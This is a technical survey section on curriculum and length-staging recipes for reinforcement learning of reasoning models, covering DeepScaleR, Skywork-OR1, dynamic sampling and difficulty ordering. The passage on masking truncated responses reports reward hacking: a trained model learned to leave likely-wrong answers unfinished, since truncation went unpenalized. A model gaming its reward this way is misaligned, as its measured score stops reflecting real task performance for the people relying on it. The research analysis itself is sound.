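In the ScaleRL study, a longer limit on response length raised the highest score that training could approach, but training took much longer to get near it. Many recipes therefore start with a short limit and raise it in stages, with each stage continuing from the model that the previous one produced. The aim is to save compute by doing the early learning on short responses and still reach the score that a long limit allows.

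### DeepScaleR and FastCuRL

Luo, Tan and colleagues (2025) used this method to train DeepScaleR, and several later recipes copied it. Their starting model had 1.5 billion parameters and had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's responses. They trained it on about 40,000 mathematics problems, limiting responses to 8,000 tokens until step 1,040, 16,000 until step 1,520 and 24,000 until the end, at about step 1,750. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 28.8% to 43.1%.

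Song, Zheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *FastCuRL* why Luo and colleagues started with a short response limit and raised it later. The starting model's long responses often contained repetition that didn't help the answer, and the short limit pushed the model to use its tokens better. Responses began to grow again after about 1,000 steps, so Luo and colleagues raised the limit. They raised it again when scores stopped improving with the limit at 16,000 tokens.

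The whole run took 3,800 A100 GPU hours. Luo and colleagues estimate that replicating DeepSeek-R1's training, with about 8,000 steps and a limit of at least 32,000 tokens, would have taken 70,000 hours, about 18 times as many. Stopping after 1,750 steps instead of 8,000 accounts for a factor of 4.6 of that difference, and using less compute per step accounts for the remaining factor of about four.

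FastCuRL starts from the same model and adds a curriculum. Song and colleagues assumed that longer questions need longer answers, and split the problems into short and long at the average question length. In the first version, the model trained on the short questions with a limit of 8,000 tokens, then on all questions with a limit of 16,000, then on the long questions, and finally on all questions again. A later version has five stages, with limits of 8,000, 16,000, 24,000, 16,000 and 16,000 tokens, so the limit comes down once. *SIRI* (2025) goes further and repeatedly alternates phases that compress the model's responses with phases that let them grow.

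FastCuRL first switched stages at about step 160, when the share of responses hitting the length limit had fallen to around 10%. Its four-stage version averaged 57.5% on five mathematics tests after about 860 steps, compared with 57.0% for DeepScaleR after 1,750. The two recipes differ in both problem order and stage timing, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the length limits.

A new stage can also change the KL penalty. Song and colleagues point out that each stage uses the latest model as its reference, so the penalty no longer pulls the model back towards the original one. A staged recipe with a KL penalty may therefore do better partly because the penalty is looser.

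The timing of the switch to a longer limit also matters, because an early switch saves little compute and a late one means the model trains for many steps on problems it can't solve within the current limit. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that learned quickly under a limit of 8,000 tokens until the limit held back further progress. A more serious risk is that the model learns to give up long reasoning that it will need later.

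### Skywork-OR1's comparison with a fixed limit

He, Liu and colleagues tested staging in isolation. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's responses, in two runs. One run limited responses to 16,000 tokens throughout, and the other limited them to 8,000 tokens until step 540 and 16,000 after that. The remaining settings were identical: 64 problems per step, 16 responses to each, two updates per batch, no KL penalty and the same entropy control.

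Both runs levelled off at about 60% on AIME 2024. In the staged run, responses and accuracy began to grow as soon as the limit rose, and the score caught up with the other run's within about 500 steps. Over 1,000 steps, staging saved about 100 hours of training. Some of that saving came after the switch, while responses were still short. Once responses have grown back, staging saves little further time per step, so the saving is a smaller share of a longer run's training time.

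The benefit here was reaching the same score with less compute. A small difference in the final score could have gone unnoticed, because each evaluation used only 8 attempts per problem. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), a report on a 7-billion-parameter Nvidia model, gives the standard deviation of an AIME 2024 score as 1.8 points with 16 attempts and 0.7 with 64. The standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of attempts, so with 8 attempts it would be about 2.5 points.

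He, Liu and colleagues also checked whether the first stage, with its short response limit, had damaged the model's ability to reason at length. They tested Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, one of their released models, allowing responses of up to 32,000 tokens. After the first stage, its average response had shrunk from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, but its accuracy on AIME 2024 was about the same as before training. Both response length and accuracy increased in the next two stages.

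### Why early gains come from shorter answers

Under a short limit, the reward depends on finishing as well as on being right. For a length limit T and a response of length |y|, the expected reward r on one problem is the sum of two cases:

E[r] = P(|y| ≤ T) × E[r given |y| ≤ T] + P(|y| > T) × 0

If p(x) is the chance that a response to problem x finishes within the limit, and a(x) is the accuracy of those that finish, then averaging over all problems gives

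training accuracy = average over x of p(x) × a(x)

Training can raise accuracy by increasing either the share of responses that finish or the share of finished responses that are correct. Suppose 60% of responses to a problem finish and 70% of those are correct, so overall accuracy is 42%. If 90% finished and 70% of those were still correct, overall accuracy would be 63%. If the share that finish stayed at 60%, overall accuracy could not exceed 60%, even if every finished response were correct. Shortening responses so that more of them finish is also easy to learn, since many long responses are repetitive and the model may already know how to solve the problem.

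The example would resemble the first 100 steps of He, Liu and colleagues' run if the share of responses that finish rose to 90% and the accuracy of those responses fell to 60%, for an overall accuracy of 54%. Accuracy among finished responses can fall even if the model's reasoning hasn't got worse, because wrong responses tend to be much longer than correct ones. On AIME 2024, Song and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's responses averaged about 52,600 characters when wrong and 21,900 when right. A short limit therefore cuts off many wrong responses, and these count as finished only once the model learns to finish within the limit. After step 100 of the run, accuracy among finished responses began to rise as well.

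Scores measured under a short limit can exaggerate progress for the same reason. The model card *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview* reports an increase from 22.9% to 33% on AIME 2024 during the 8,000-token stage. Yet the starting model scored 28.8% in the standard evaluation, which allows longer responses. If the limit explains the gap between 22.9% and 28.8%, more than half of the 10-point gain could have come from the model learning to solve problems within 8,000 tokens that it could already solve with more.

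### Tests of masking truncated responses

He, Liu and colleagues tried two versions of overlong filtering, or masking. Both give cut-off responses an advantage of zero, but only one excludes these responses when computing the group's mean and standard deviation. The table shows the advantages in an invented group of eight responses, of which three are correct, two are wrong and three are cut off.

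| Treatment | Correct | Wrong | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Masked, left out of the group average | +0.82 | −1.22 | 0 |
| Masked, kept in the group average | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0 |

When the average left out cut-off responses, accuracy among finished responses rose, as the researchers had intended. But more and more responses hit the length limit, and overall training accuracy fell. He, Liu and colleagues regard this as a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward without doing the task better. This could happen because, as the middle row of the table shows, a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1.22 and running past the limit carries none, so not finishing is the better outcome on a problem the model will probably get wrong.

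Keeping cut-off responses in the average gave results between the other two. In the example, keeping them makes the finished responses' advantages add up to +2.32, so the update favours finishing overall. Leaving them out of the average makes that sum zero, which removes this effect.

Neither version improved accuracy with a 32,000-token response limit, and the unmasked model used far fewer tokens. Its accuracy also rose further in the next stage. He, Liu and colleagues therefore left masking out of their recipe. *MiroMind-M1* (2025) also gives cut-off responses no reward. Its 32-billion-parameter model has nearly the same accuracy as the preview version of Skywork-OR1-32B and writes much shorter responses, but the two models also differ in other ways.

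*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* compared masking overlong responses with penalizing them at four successive length limits. At 8,000 tokens, where about 30% of responses were initially too long, masking clearly helped. The benefit was smaller at 16,000 tokens and almost gone at 24,000. At 32,000 tokens, masking lowered the score from 71.4% to 70.2% on AIME 2024 and from 48.0% to 45.1% on a set of recent programming problems.

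The two studies agree that masking is unnecessary under long limits, but they disagree about the 8,000-token stage. Their starting models differ, but the share of cut-off responses was similar (40% and 30%), so the amount of truncation doesn't explain the disagreement.

Masking might still help a model use more tokens than it had in training. *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview*, a model card from the group behind DeepScaleR, credits masking with letting a model trained at 32,000 tokens work well at 64,000. In Nvidia's experiment, the masked model gained more from the extra tokens than the unmasked one, 2.2 points on AIME 2024 compared with 1.6, but its score was still slightly lower, at 72.4% compared with 73.0%. The gap on the programming problems stayed at about 3 points.

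### Whether a short first stage improves the final score

*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* also reports a higher final score from staging, whereas He, Liu and colleagues found that it only saved compute. The Nvidia researchers trained their model with a limit of 16,000 tokens, either from the start or after a first stage at 8,000. The table shows the model's accuracy on AIME 2025, averaged over 64 attempts.

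| Steps at 8,000 tokens | Score before the 16,000-token stage | Score after it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 51.8% |
| 1,200 | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| 1,600 | 46.5% | 56.7% |
| 2,300 | 46.8% | 54.8% |

The first stage lowered the score, but the model then improved faster and levelled off about 5 points higher than the model that skipped that stage. Its average response length fell from more than 5,000 tokens to about 4,000 during the first 600 steps and then stayed there. The researchers suggest that the model had imitated responses from a much larger model, which were too long and complex for it to reproduce well, and that the short limit made it reason more compactly. It could then use the additional tokens for harder problems.

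The runs with a first stage had more training in total, but this probably does not explain their lead. Nearly doubling the first stage, from 1,200 to 2,300 steps, brought no further gain, and the run without a first stage had stopped improving. The first stage also used easier problems, so the benefit could come from those problems, from the short limit on response length, or from both.

Early stages with shorter limits can do lasting harm when the starting model depends on very long responses. *GLM-4.5* (2025) trains a 355-billion-parameter model in a single stage with a limit of 64,000 tokens. The starting model had already learned from examples to write responses of that length. In the paper's experiments, adding earlier stages with shorter limits made the model lose some of its ability to reason at length, and the final stage did not fully restore it.

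These findings are compatible if the effect of a short limit depends on how much the model has to cut to fit within it. Nvidia's model averaged about 5,000 tokens on its first-stage problems, so most responses already fitted into 8,000, and the model could often shorten the rest enough by cutting repetition. A model that needs tens of thousands of tokens for a hard problem also has to drop useful steps, and the reward then favours responses without them.

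Scores recorded at the end of each stage can't show whether training in stages works better than training at the full length from the start. DeepCoder-14B's score on a programming test, for example, rose from 54% to 58% as its response limit went from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, according to its developers' model card. The increase shows that training continued to help, but a run at 32,000 tokens from the start might have reached the same score.

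### Long inputs

Some recipes stage the length of the input, such as a set of documents that the model must read before answering. The input limit determines which problems the model sees or how much material comes with them. It doesn't cut off the model's reasoning, so the argument about shorter answers doesn't apply. Input staging is closer to a curriculum, and its main benefit appears to be stability.

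Wan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *QwenLong-L1*, compared reinforcement learning on short and long inputs. With long inputs, rewards rose more slowly, entropy fell further, and the KL divergence, which they tracked but did not penalize, spiked suddenly. They then split training into two phases. The first used problems with inputs of up to 20,000 tokens, and the second used problems with inputs of 20,000 to 60,000 tokens, along with the hardest problems from the first phase. The response limit was 10,000 tokens in both.

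Models trained in phases scored higher than models trained in a single stage on seven document-reading tests. This held for both GRPO and DAPO, with and without prior fine-tuning on example answers. In the single-stage runs, KL divergence fluctuated and entropy collapsed, so the higher scores may come from avoiding this instability. Phases helped less after fine-tuning, which had already given the model some practice with long documents.

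Another experiment by Wan and colleagues suggests that fine-tuning can replace much of the benefit of phased training. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on longer documents and then applied reinforcement learning in a single stage. It averaged 67.4%, compared with 68.2% for a model fine-tuned on shorter documents and then trained in phases. Reinforcement learning added only 0.3 points for the first model and 3.2 for the second, so most of the first model's ability came from the fine-tuning examples.

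*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a similar problem in programming tasks that require a model to read several files. Performance suffered when training began with inputs of 24,000 tokens, but not when inputs started at 16,000 tokens and then increased to 24,000. The response limit stayed at 16,000 tokens throughout. The gradual increase especially helped models with 8 billion parameters, which handle long inputs less well than larger models.

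Input and response length can still affect each other. *QwenLong-L1.5* (2025) kept its predecessor's staged inputs to avoid instability and found that the model's reasoning generally grew longer as its inputs did. Under a fixed response limit, longer inputs can therefore cause more cut-off answers, which brings back the problems of short response limits.

Researchers were still training in stages of growing input length in 2026. *Highlight-Then-Summarize* (2026) trains models with 7 and 14 billion parameters in stages with total lengths of about 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. Responses are limited to 2,048 tokens, and the rewards are the same at every stage. *LoongRL* (2025) avoids the compute-heavy later stages. It trains with about 16,000 tokens of context on problems designed to teach a general method for searching long texts, and its models also improve on much longer inputs. Its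 three training stages differ in problem difficulty rather than input length.

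## Ordering and filtering problems by difficulty

"Curriculum" can mean several different things in a reinforcement learning recipe, and some have much better evidence behind them than others.

- Ordering determines when the model sees each problem, usually with easy problems first.
- Filtering removes problems from the training set once they have stopped teaching the model anything.
- Dynamic sampling discards zero-variance groups after the model has answered, and draws new problems until the batch is full.

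Filtering and dynamic sampling both deal with zero-variance groups, whose responses all get the same reward. Ordering is instead meant to let skills learned on easy problems carry over to harder ones. *CurveRL* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies reweighting, which keeps every problem but changes how strongly each one influences the update. Reweighting can't give a zero-variance group a learning signal, because its advantages are zero and stay zero at any weight.

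### How often a group teaches the model anything

If a model solves a problem with probability p, all 8 responses in a group are correct with probability p⁸, and all 8 are wrong with probability (1 − p)⁸. In every other case the group is informative, so

chance of an informative group = 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

At p = 0.5, each of the two subtracted terms is 0.004, and the group is informative 99% of the time. At p = 0.9, all 8 responses are correct 43% of the time, so the group is informative 57% of the time. At p = 0.01, all 8 are wrong 92% of the time, so the group is informative 8% of the time. The chance is also 8% for a problem that the model solves 99% of the time.

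The average number of responses needed to get one informative group is the group size divided by the chance that a group is informative. *Prism-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training robot controllers, also gives this formula.

| Success rate | Informative groups of 8 | Responses per informative group | Informative groups of 16 | Responses per informative group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 8 | over 99% | 16 |
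| 0.9 | 57% | 14 | 81% | 20 |
| 0.01 | 8% | 104 | 15% | 108 |

Suppose a batch has 100 problems. The model solves 40 of them half the time, 40 of them 90% of the time, and the other 20 only 1% of the time. On average, 64 of the 100 groups are informative, so the model writes 800 responses and learns from 512.

### What dynamic sampling costs

To fill that batch with 100 informative groups, the software must draw 156 problems on average, and the model writes 1,250 responses instead of 800. Dynamic sampling makes updates less noisy, since each one averages over a full batch, and the software no longer uses training compute on groups that contribute nothing. It doesn't make generation more efficient, because 100 responses yield 8 informative groups with or without it.

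Dynamic sampling also shifts training towards problems of medium difficulty, although it never measures difficulty. In the example, problems that the model solves half the time grow from 40% of the batch to 62%, while those it solves 1% of the time shrink from 20% to 2%.

Comparing recipes after equal numbers of training steps favours dynamic sampling, because it has used more responses by then. The 8-point gain in *DAPO*'s ablation therefore doesn't show how much each extra response helped. *Follow the Mixed Groups* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by counting every response the model generates, including those in discarded groups. Dynamic sampling also doesn't always help. In *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 70.6% on four tests with resampling and 71.2% without it, and the researchers left resampling out of their experiments with larger models.

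The amount of computation also depends on how the software draws new problems. *ReToolSQL* (2026), a recipe for training models to write database queries, draws 12 candidate problems for every place in the batch, with 16 responses to each. The model writes 192 responses per place, and at most 16 of them enter the update. This is a reasonable precaution when problems are very hard, because at a success rate of 1%, fewer than 2 of the 12 groups would be informative on average. But when most problems are of medium difficulty, the software also throws away many informative groups.

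Training can skip generating groups that are predicted to be uninformative. *Selective Rollout* (2026) describes an existing method, GRESO, that makes this prediction from a problem's rewards in earlier passes through the data. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a difficulty estimator to select problems with intermediate predicted success rates. When a method wrongly predicts that a group will be uninformative, the model misses a problem it would have learned from.

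### Removing problems the model has mastered

Khatri and colleagues tested a simpler filter, taken from the POLARIS recipe. It tracks the model's success rate on each problem and permanently removes any problem with a rate of at least 90%. The rationale is that a problem that has become easy usually stays easy. With 16 responses per problem, reaching the threshold requires at least 15 correct answers. If removal depended on a single group of 16 responses, a problem with a true success rate of 80% would have a 14% chance of being removed, so the filter would discard some problems too early.

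Adding this filter to the plain baseline raised the fitted ceiling in the short first round of tests. When the researchers later removed the filter from the finished ScaleRL recipe, the ceiling changed by no more than the margin of error. The paper's summary, which rests on the later experiment, lists data curricula among the changes that mainly affect speed.

An overlap between two filters could explain the difference. In the baseline, zero-variance groups dilute the average loss, and their share grows as the model masters more problems. Removing easy problems reduces this dilution. ScaleRL already excludes zero-variance groups from the average, so the easy-problem filter has less dilution to remove. The filter still speeds up training by saving the time the model would spend answering problems it has mastered.

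ScaleRL doesn't replace the groups it leaves out, so its batches shrink. The smaller batches probably matter little, since cutting the batch size by a third hardly changed the ceiling. But the explanation is still a conjecture, because no run removed both filters from the finished recipe.

*Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that filtering saves compute. Its method replaces mastered questions with harder ones during training. Using 13,100 questions per pass, it outperformed random sampling with 100,000 and matched two baselines that left out easy questions from the start. A version with a larger pool and 82,400 questions per pass beat all three baselines, but because the pool and the amount of training both grew, that gain can't be attributed to the replacement rule alone.

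### Ordering problems with equal numbers of updates

Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, tested ordering by itself. They generated three kinds of problem whose difficulty they could set exactly.

- Chain problems describe people who give each other objects or compare how many they have, so each step needs the result of the previous one. The models trained on problems with 1 to 5 steps and took tests with 6 to 18.
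- Sum problems ask for the total of several quantities. Training covered 2 to 10 quantities, and the tests covered 11 to 19.
- Knights-and-knaves puzzles ask which characters always tell the truth and which always lie. Training used 3 to 6 characters, and the tests used 7 to 10.

Ordering ought to help here if it helps anywhere, because solving a harder problem involves the same operations as solving an easier one.

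The researchers trained six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters. They compared random sampling from all difficulty levels with four other schedules. Two went through the levels one at a time, one from easy to hard and the other from hard to easy. The other two started with a single level, the easiest in one and the hardest in the other, and gradually added the rest. All schedules used the same batch size and number of updates. A run on chain problems presented about 49,000 problems, counting repeats.

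The table shows accuracy on unseen difficulties before training and after GRPO. The easy-to-hard runs took one level at a time.

| Problems | Model | Before training | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, 10 steps | Llama 3.2 1B | 5% | 60% | 63% |
| Chain, 11–18 steps | Llama 3.2 1B | 3% | 27% | 28% |
| Chain, 11–18 steps | Llama 3.2 3B | 44% | 87% | 87% |
| Chain, 11–18 steps | Qwen3 0.6B | 20% | 28% | 30% |
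| Sum, 16–19 quantities | Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 53% | 52% |
| Sum, 16–19 quantities | Llama 3.2 3B | 10% | 87% | 85% |
| Sum, 16–19 quantities | Qwen3 0.6B | 51% | 59% | 58% |

Training raised accuracy by up to 77 points, while the order of the problems changed it by at most 3. Easy-to-hard training was slightly ahead on chain problems and slightly behind on sums. Each level had 128 test problems, so the scores in the first row have a standard error of about 4 points, and a difference of 3 points could easily be chance. No other schedule had a consistent advantage, including the two that began with the hardest problems. Response lengths were similar under all five schedules. Experiments with PPO and with supervised fine-tuning led to the same conclusion.

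Mordig and colleagues note that their problems lack the varied language of real ones, that larger models or other learning rates might behave differently, and that none of their schedules adapted to the model's progress. They compared final accuracy after a fixed number of updates, so ordering might still have made training faster. The same number of updates can also take different amounts of compute, because harder problems are longer.

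The models' starting ability may be another reason order made so little difference. Before training, even Llama 3.2 1B solved 4% of the hardest sum problems in the training range. At that rate, 28% of groups of 8 would be informative, so random sampling would give the model something to learn from at every difficulty level from the first step. Starting with easy problems can help more when the model almost never solves the harder ones.

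### Experiments in which easy-to-hard training wins

Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, found large gains on some tasks. They divided problems into four levels, numbered 0 to 3, and shifted gradually from easy to hard. At step t of T, their Gaussian schedule gives level k the weight

exp( −(x − k)² / 2σ² ), with x = 3(t/T)^β

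and converts the weights into sampling probabilities. The centre x moves from the easiest level to the hardest. A smaller β moves it away from the easy problems sooner, and a larger σ spreads sampling over more levels. If both are 0.5, then x is 1.5 a quarter of the way through training. The model then draws 49% of its problems from each of the two middle levels and about 1% from each of the others.

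The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the hardest level of each of three tasks. In Blocksworld, the model must plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks. Countdown is the number game described earlier, and MATH is a collection of competition problems.

| Schedule | Blocksworld | Countdown | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mix of all levels | 26.3% | 18.1% | 46.3% |
| One level at a time, easy to hard | 5.8% | 31.5% | 46.7% |
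| Gaussian, β = 0.25, σ = 0.75 | 32.9% | 18.9% | 47.9% |
| Gaussian, β = 0.5, σ = 0.5 | 10.5% | 41.0% | 48.7% |
| Gaussian, β = 0.75, σ = 0.25 | 2.0% | 17.1% | 46.7% |

The best Gaussian schedule on Countdown beat the equal mix by 23 points, but the same settings scored 16 points below it on Blocksworld. Only the settings in the third row beat the equal mix on all three tasks, and they led by less than a point on Countdown. Parashar and colleagues report the best of the three settings for each task in their main comparison, which gives their method more chances to win than the baseline had. The paper also lists two scores for the equal mix on Blocksworld, 26.3% and 21.1%, so differences of a few points on that task mean little.

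Results for Llama 3.2 3B were mixed too. On the hardest MATH problems, the Gaussian schedule reached 32.3%, compared with 22.0% for the equal mix. But the untrained model scored 24.1%, so training on the equal mix lowered the score, and part of the gap may reflect a failure of that baseline run. On Countdown, the equal mix scored slightly higher than the Gaussian schedule, at 47.9% compared with 46.5%.

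Including easy problems in training helps, even if it doesn't matter when they appear in the run. When the Qwen model trained only on the hardest level, it scored 0% on hard Blocksworld problems and 38.2% on hard MATH problems, both well below its scores with the equal mix, which includes easy problems. The model learns nothing from problems it never solves, but training on easier ones can give it skills that let it occasionally solve harder ones.

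Parashar and colleagues also tested Self-Evolve, a method that favours problems with a success rate of about 50%. These problems are almost certain to give informative groups, yet Self-Evolve scored 13.8% on hard Blocksworld problems and 17.8% on hard Countdown problems, no better than the equal mix on either. It gained 2.3 points on MATH. An informative group guarantees an update, but what the model learns from it may be of little use on the hardest problems.

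The paper's mathematical argument for curricula is also narrower in scope than the experiments. In its three-stage numerical example, each stage needs about half as many samples as the next, so the whole curriculum needs 1.77 times as many samples as its final stage. The curriculum saves samples in this example because the paper assumes that training on the hardest task alone would take 1.8 times as many samples as the final stage. The argument doesn't show that easy-to-hard order beats an equal mix of the same problems, because it compares the curriculum only with training on the hardest task.

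The gains also appeared when the models had 32 attempts at each problem. On OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, the Gaussian schedule raised Qwen's pass@32 from 33.3% to 39.3% and Llama's from 22.0% to 28.6%. Curricula may therefore do more than make a model reliable on problems it can already solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that some training problems that a model had failed 256 times became solvable after curriculum training. Some of these changes could be due to luck. A model with a constant success rate of 0.2% would fail all 256 attempts 60% of the time, and would then have a 40% chance of at least one success in the next 256.

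*AdaCuRL* (2025) reports better test results from a curriculum that adapts to the model than from shuffled data. Its recipe also updates the reference model for the KL penalty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ordering. The higher training rewards are also weak evidence, because a curriculum can raise the average reward by choosing easier problems.

### Forgetting and the training budget

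Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, found that training on a uniform mix of difficulties beat easy-to-hard training when the total budget was fixed. They trained a model with 107 million parameters from scratch on invented stories about people and their possessions, then trained it with GRPO on 220,000 tasks. They varied difficulty in two ways, by the number of reasoning steps and by the amount of distracting detail. In both cases, the uniform mix did better than three successive blocks of increasing difficulty, and three blocks did better than six.

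The researchers suggest that the model forgets some of what it learned earlier each time the block changes, and that adapting to the new problems uses up part of the budget. The easy-to-hard schedules improved results in harder regions but reduced overall coverage, so a curriculum could look better on a test with only hard problems and worse on a broader one. The evidence comes from one very small model with one run per schedule, and the uncertainty estimates account for the choice of test problems but not for variation between training runs.

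Zhu and colleagues point out that several studies with positive results, including the one by Parashar and colleagues, did not fix the total budget. Model size is a less likely reason for the disagreement, since Parashar and colleagues' 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models fall within the range that Mordig and colleagues tested. All three studies also compare ordered training with a mix of difficulty levels, so their baselines are similar. The tasks and schedules differ more. A gradual shift in difficulty keeps some easy problems in the batch, which should reduce forgetting, whereas a strict order lowered the larger model's score on hard Blocksworld problems from 38.9% to zero.

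### Evidence from supervised fine-tuning

Some studies of problem ordering use only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates written solutions. Even hard problems come with a solution to learn from, so zero-variance groups don't arise and one reason for starting with easy problems disappears. These studies provide only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 20,000 mathematics problems. They ranked the problems by several measures of difficulty, and no order was best in every case. When they ranked problems by the number of reasoning steps, Llama scored 70.9% on grade-school problems with hard-to-easy training, 62.5% with shuffled data and 60.4% with easy-to-hard training. On competition problems, Gemma did best with easy-to-hard training, scoring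 25.8%, compared with 21.7% for shuffled data and 19.5% for the reverse order.

In *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, Ding and Ye (2026) offer an explanation based on transfer between difficulty levels. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model with equal budgets. Strict easy-to-hard training scored 20.5% on Sudoku, compared with 16.4% for random order, but random order did better on programming, with 60.7% compared with 58.0%. On synthetic mathematics problems, the best schedule was a curriculum that drew half of each stage's problems from random levels.

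To measure transfer, they estimated how much a training step on the hardest problems would also reduce the loss on easier ones. Transfer was strong on Sudoku, where late training on hard puzzles preserved the model's ability to solve easy ones. It was much weaker on the other two tasks, so the model needed continued training on easier problems.

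## Hints and easier problems when the model never succeeds

GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every response to it fails, which happens often on hard training sets. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved fewer than half of *DAPO*'s 17,000 problems with 32 attempts at each. Dynamic sampling discards these groups of failed responses. Other recipes try to make success possible by adding easier problems or by giving the model part of a solution as a hint.

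Generating more responses helps only if the model has a realistic chance of success. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average has a 37% chance of failing 10,000 times in a row. *QuestA* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that if the model's success rate on every problem is below δ, training on about 1/δ responses has a substantial chance of leaving the model unchanged.

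Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, tested how much ordinary training helps on problems the model initially never solves. Qwen3-1.7B failed all 64 attempts at each of 147 problems in a set of 2,000 competition problems. They then trained it with GRPO on the full set for 1,200 steps, which gave it about 600 attempts at each problem. Afterwards it still failed all 8 test attempts on more than 75% of the 147, and progress on them had levelled off by about step 400. Eight attempts can miss a small improvement, since a model with a 5% success rate on a problem would fail all eight 66% of the time. But the plateau suggests that more training of the same kind would have added little.

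### The zero-reward experiment

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) compares four methods on a synthetic task. Each problem lists the connections in a star-shaped graph, whose branches all start from one central node. The model must write out the path from the centre to the end of a particular branch. The hard version has 10 branches of length 10, and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never solved it in training.

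- Dr. GRPO uses only the outcome reward.
- VinePPO improves credit assignment, meaning that it tries to work out which steps deserve the reward. It has the model finish each partial solution several times and scores a step by the change in success rate.
- Progress Rewards make a similar estimate with a different model, called the prover, and add it to the outcome signal.
- Best-of-N fine-tuning aims for at least one correct answer among N attempts, which should encourage diverse responses.

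The success rates of all four methods stayed at zero. The researchers trained VinePPO and Progress Rewards for about five times as long as the others because each of their steps was roughly five times slower. On an easier version with 3 branches of length 3, which the model solved about 20% of the time before training, all four succeeded, and VinePPO needed fewer steps than Dr. GRPO. A programming error is therefore unlikely to explain the failures, although the researchers had to implement some of the methods themselves.

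VinePPO failed because its "dense" rewards still depend on final answers. If 1 of 3 continuations sampled before a step succeeds and 2 of 3 sampled after it succeed, the step's advantage is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. If no continuation ever succeeds, every step has an advantage of 0 − 0 = 0, just as in GRPO.

Progress Rewards can avoid this with a prover that sometimes succeeds. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two provers, which solved about 65% and 85% of the hard problems and gave non-zero step rewards about 50% and 60% of the time. The trained model still never succeeded, and its responses often degenerated into repeated words or characters. The researchers suspect that the provers behaved too differently from the model being trained for their scores to be useful.

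Best-of-N fine-tuning also made the model repeat itself, because its formula gives failed responses very large negative weights when failure is almost certain. A stronger KL penalty prevented the repetition but didn't produce any correct answers.

When half the training problems were easier ones with 5 branches of length 5, a model trained with plain Dr. GRPO learned to solve the hard version. Two other easy sets didn't help. With 2 branches of length 5, the model learned to explore only two branches before answering. With 5 branches of length 2, it learned to look up the answer directly and never needed to backtrack. Mixing all three easy sets with the hard problems also worked, so this approach didn't require knowing in advance which set would help.

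The 65% prover had trained only on problems with 5 branches of length 5, so the skill transferred well. The benefit came from added data, which a program can generate with almost no effort and any baseline could have used. But the experiment covers only one small model and one task, in which easy and hard problems need the same search procedure.

### When easier problems don't transfer

Qu and colleagues found the opposite on mathematics. They selected 256 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts and added 256 that it solved about 30% of the time. Training on the mixture sped up early progress on the hard problems, but the model's score on them then levelled off below what it reached when trained on the hard problems alone. Adding problems with a 60% success rate left even more of the hard ones unsolved.

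They attribute this to ray interference, in which updates improve problems that already earn rewards and hold back progress on the rest. In a smaller experiment with one hard and one easy problem, a closely related easy problem slightly sped up learning on the hard one, while an unrelated easy problem slowed it greatly. The model initially solved both easy problems about equally often, so difficulty doesn't explain the difference.

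Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, also found that the benefit of training on easier problems depends on how they relate to the hard ones. In their task, the model writes programs in an invented language to sort robots that carry coloured tape. The target problems ask for a program that accepts tapes containing a given sequence of colours. Training first on other pattern-matching problems led to near-complete mastery of the target, but training first on problems that treat the colours as binary numbers did not, although the two sets were about equally difficult. Easier problems therefore seem to help when they teach a procedure that the hard problem needs. This is easier to arrange in a synthetic task than in a mixed collection of competition problems.

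Encouraging more varied attempts didn't help the model solve the hard mathematics problems either. Qu and colleagues tried an entropy bonus and a much looser upper clipping limit. Both made entropy rise sharply, but the model solved about as few hard problems as with ordinary training. Optimizing pass@k directly did worse than optimizing pass@1, because it also depends on at least one attempt succeeding.

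Partial credit can help when a program can measure it in a failed response. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on programming problems that it had failed in all 128 attempts. GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress, so they rewarded the share of test cases that each program passed. A program that passes 6 of 10 tests earns 0.6 under this reward, whereas VinePPO's step scores would have been zero at the start of this run. Progress soon stalled, with fewer than 1% of programs passing every test. The researchers then switched back to the pass-or-fail reward, and the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps before climbing to nearly 100%. The model never solved a harder family of these problems even with this method, and most mathematics problems don't come with test cases.

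### How QuestA uses hints

QuestA makes hard problems easier by showing the model part of a worked solution. Li and colleagues used it to train Nemotron-1.5B, a small model that already reasoned well.

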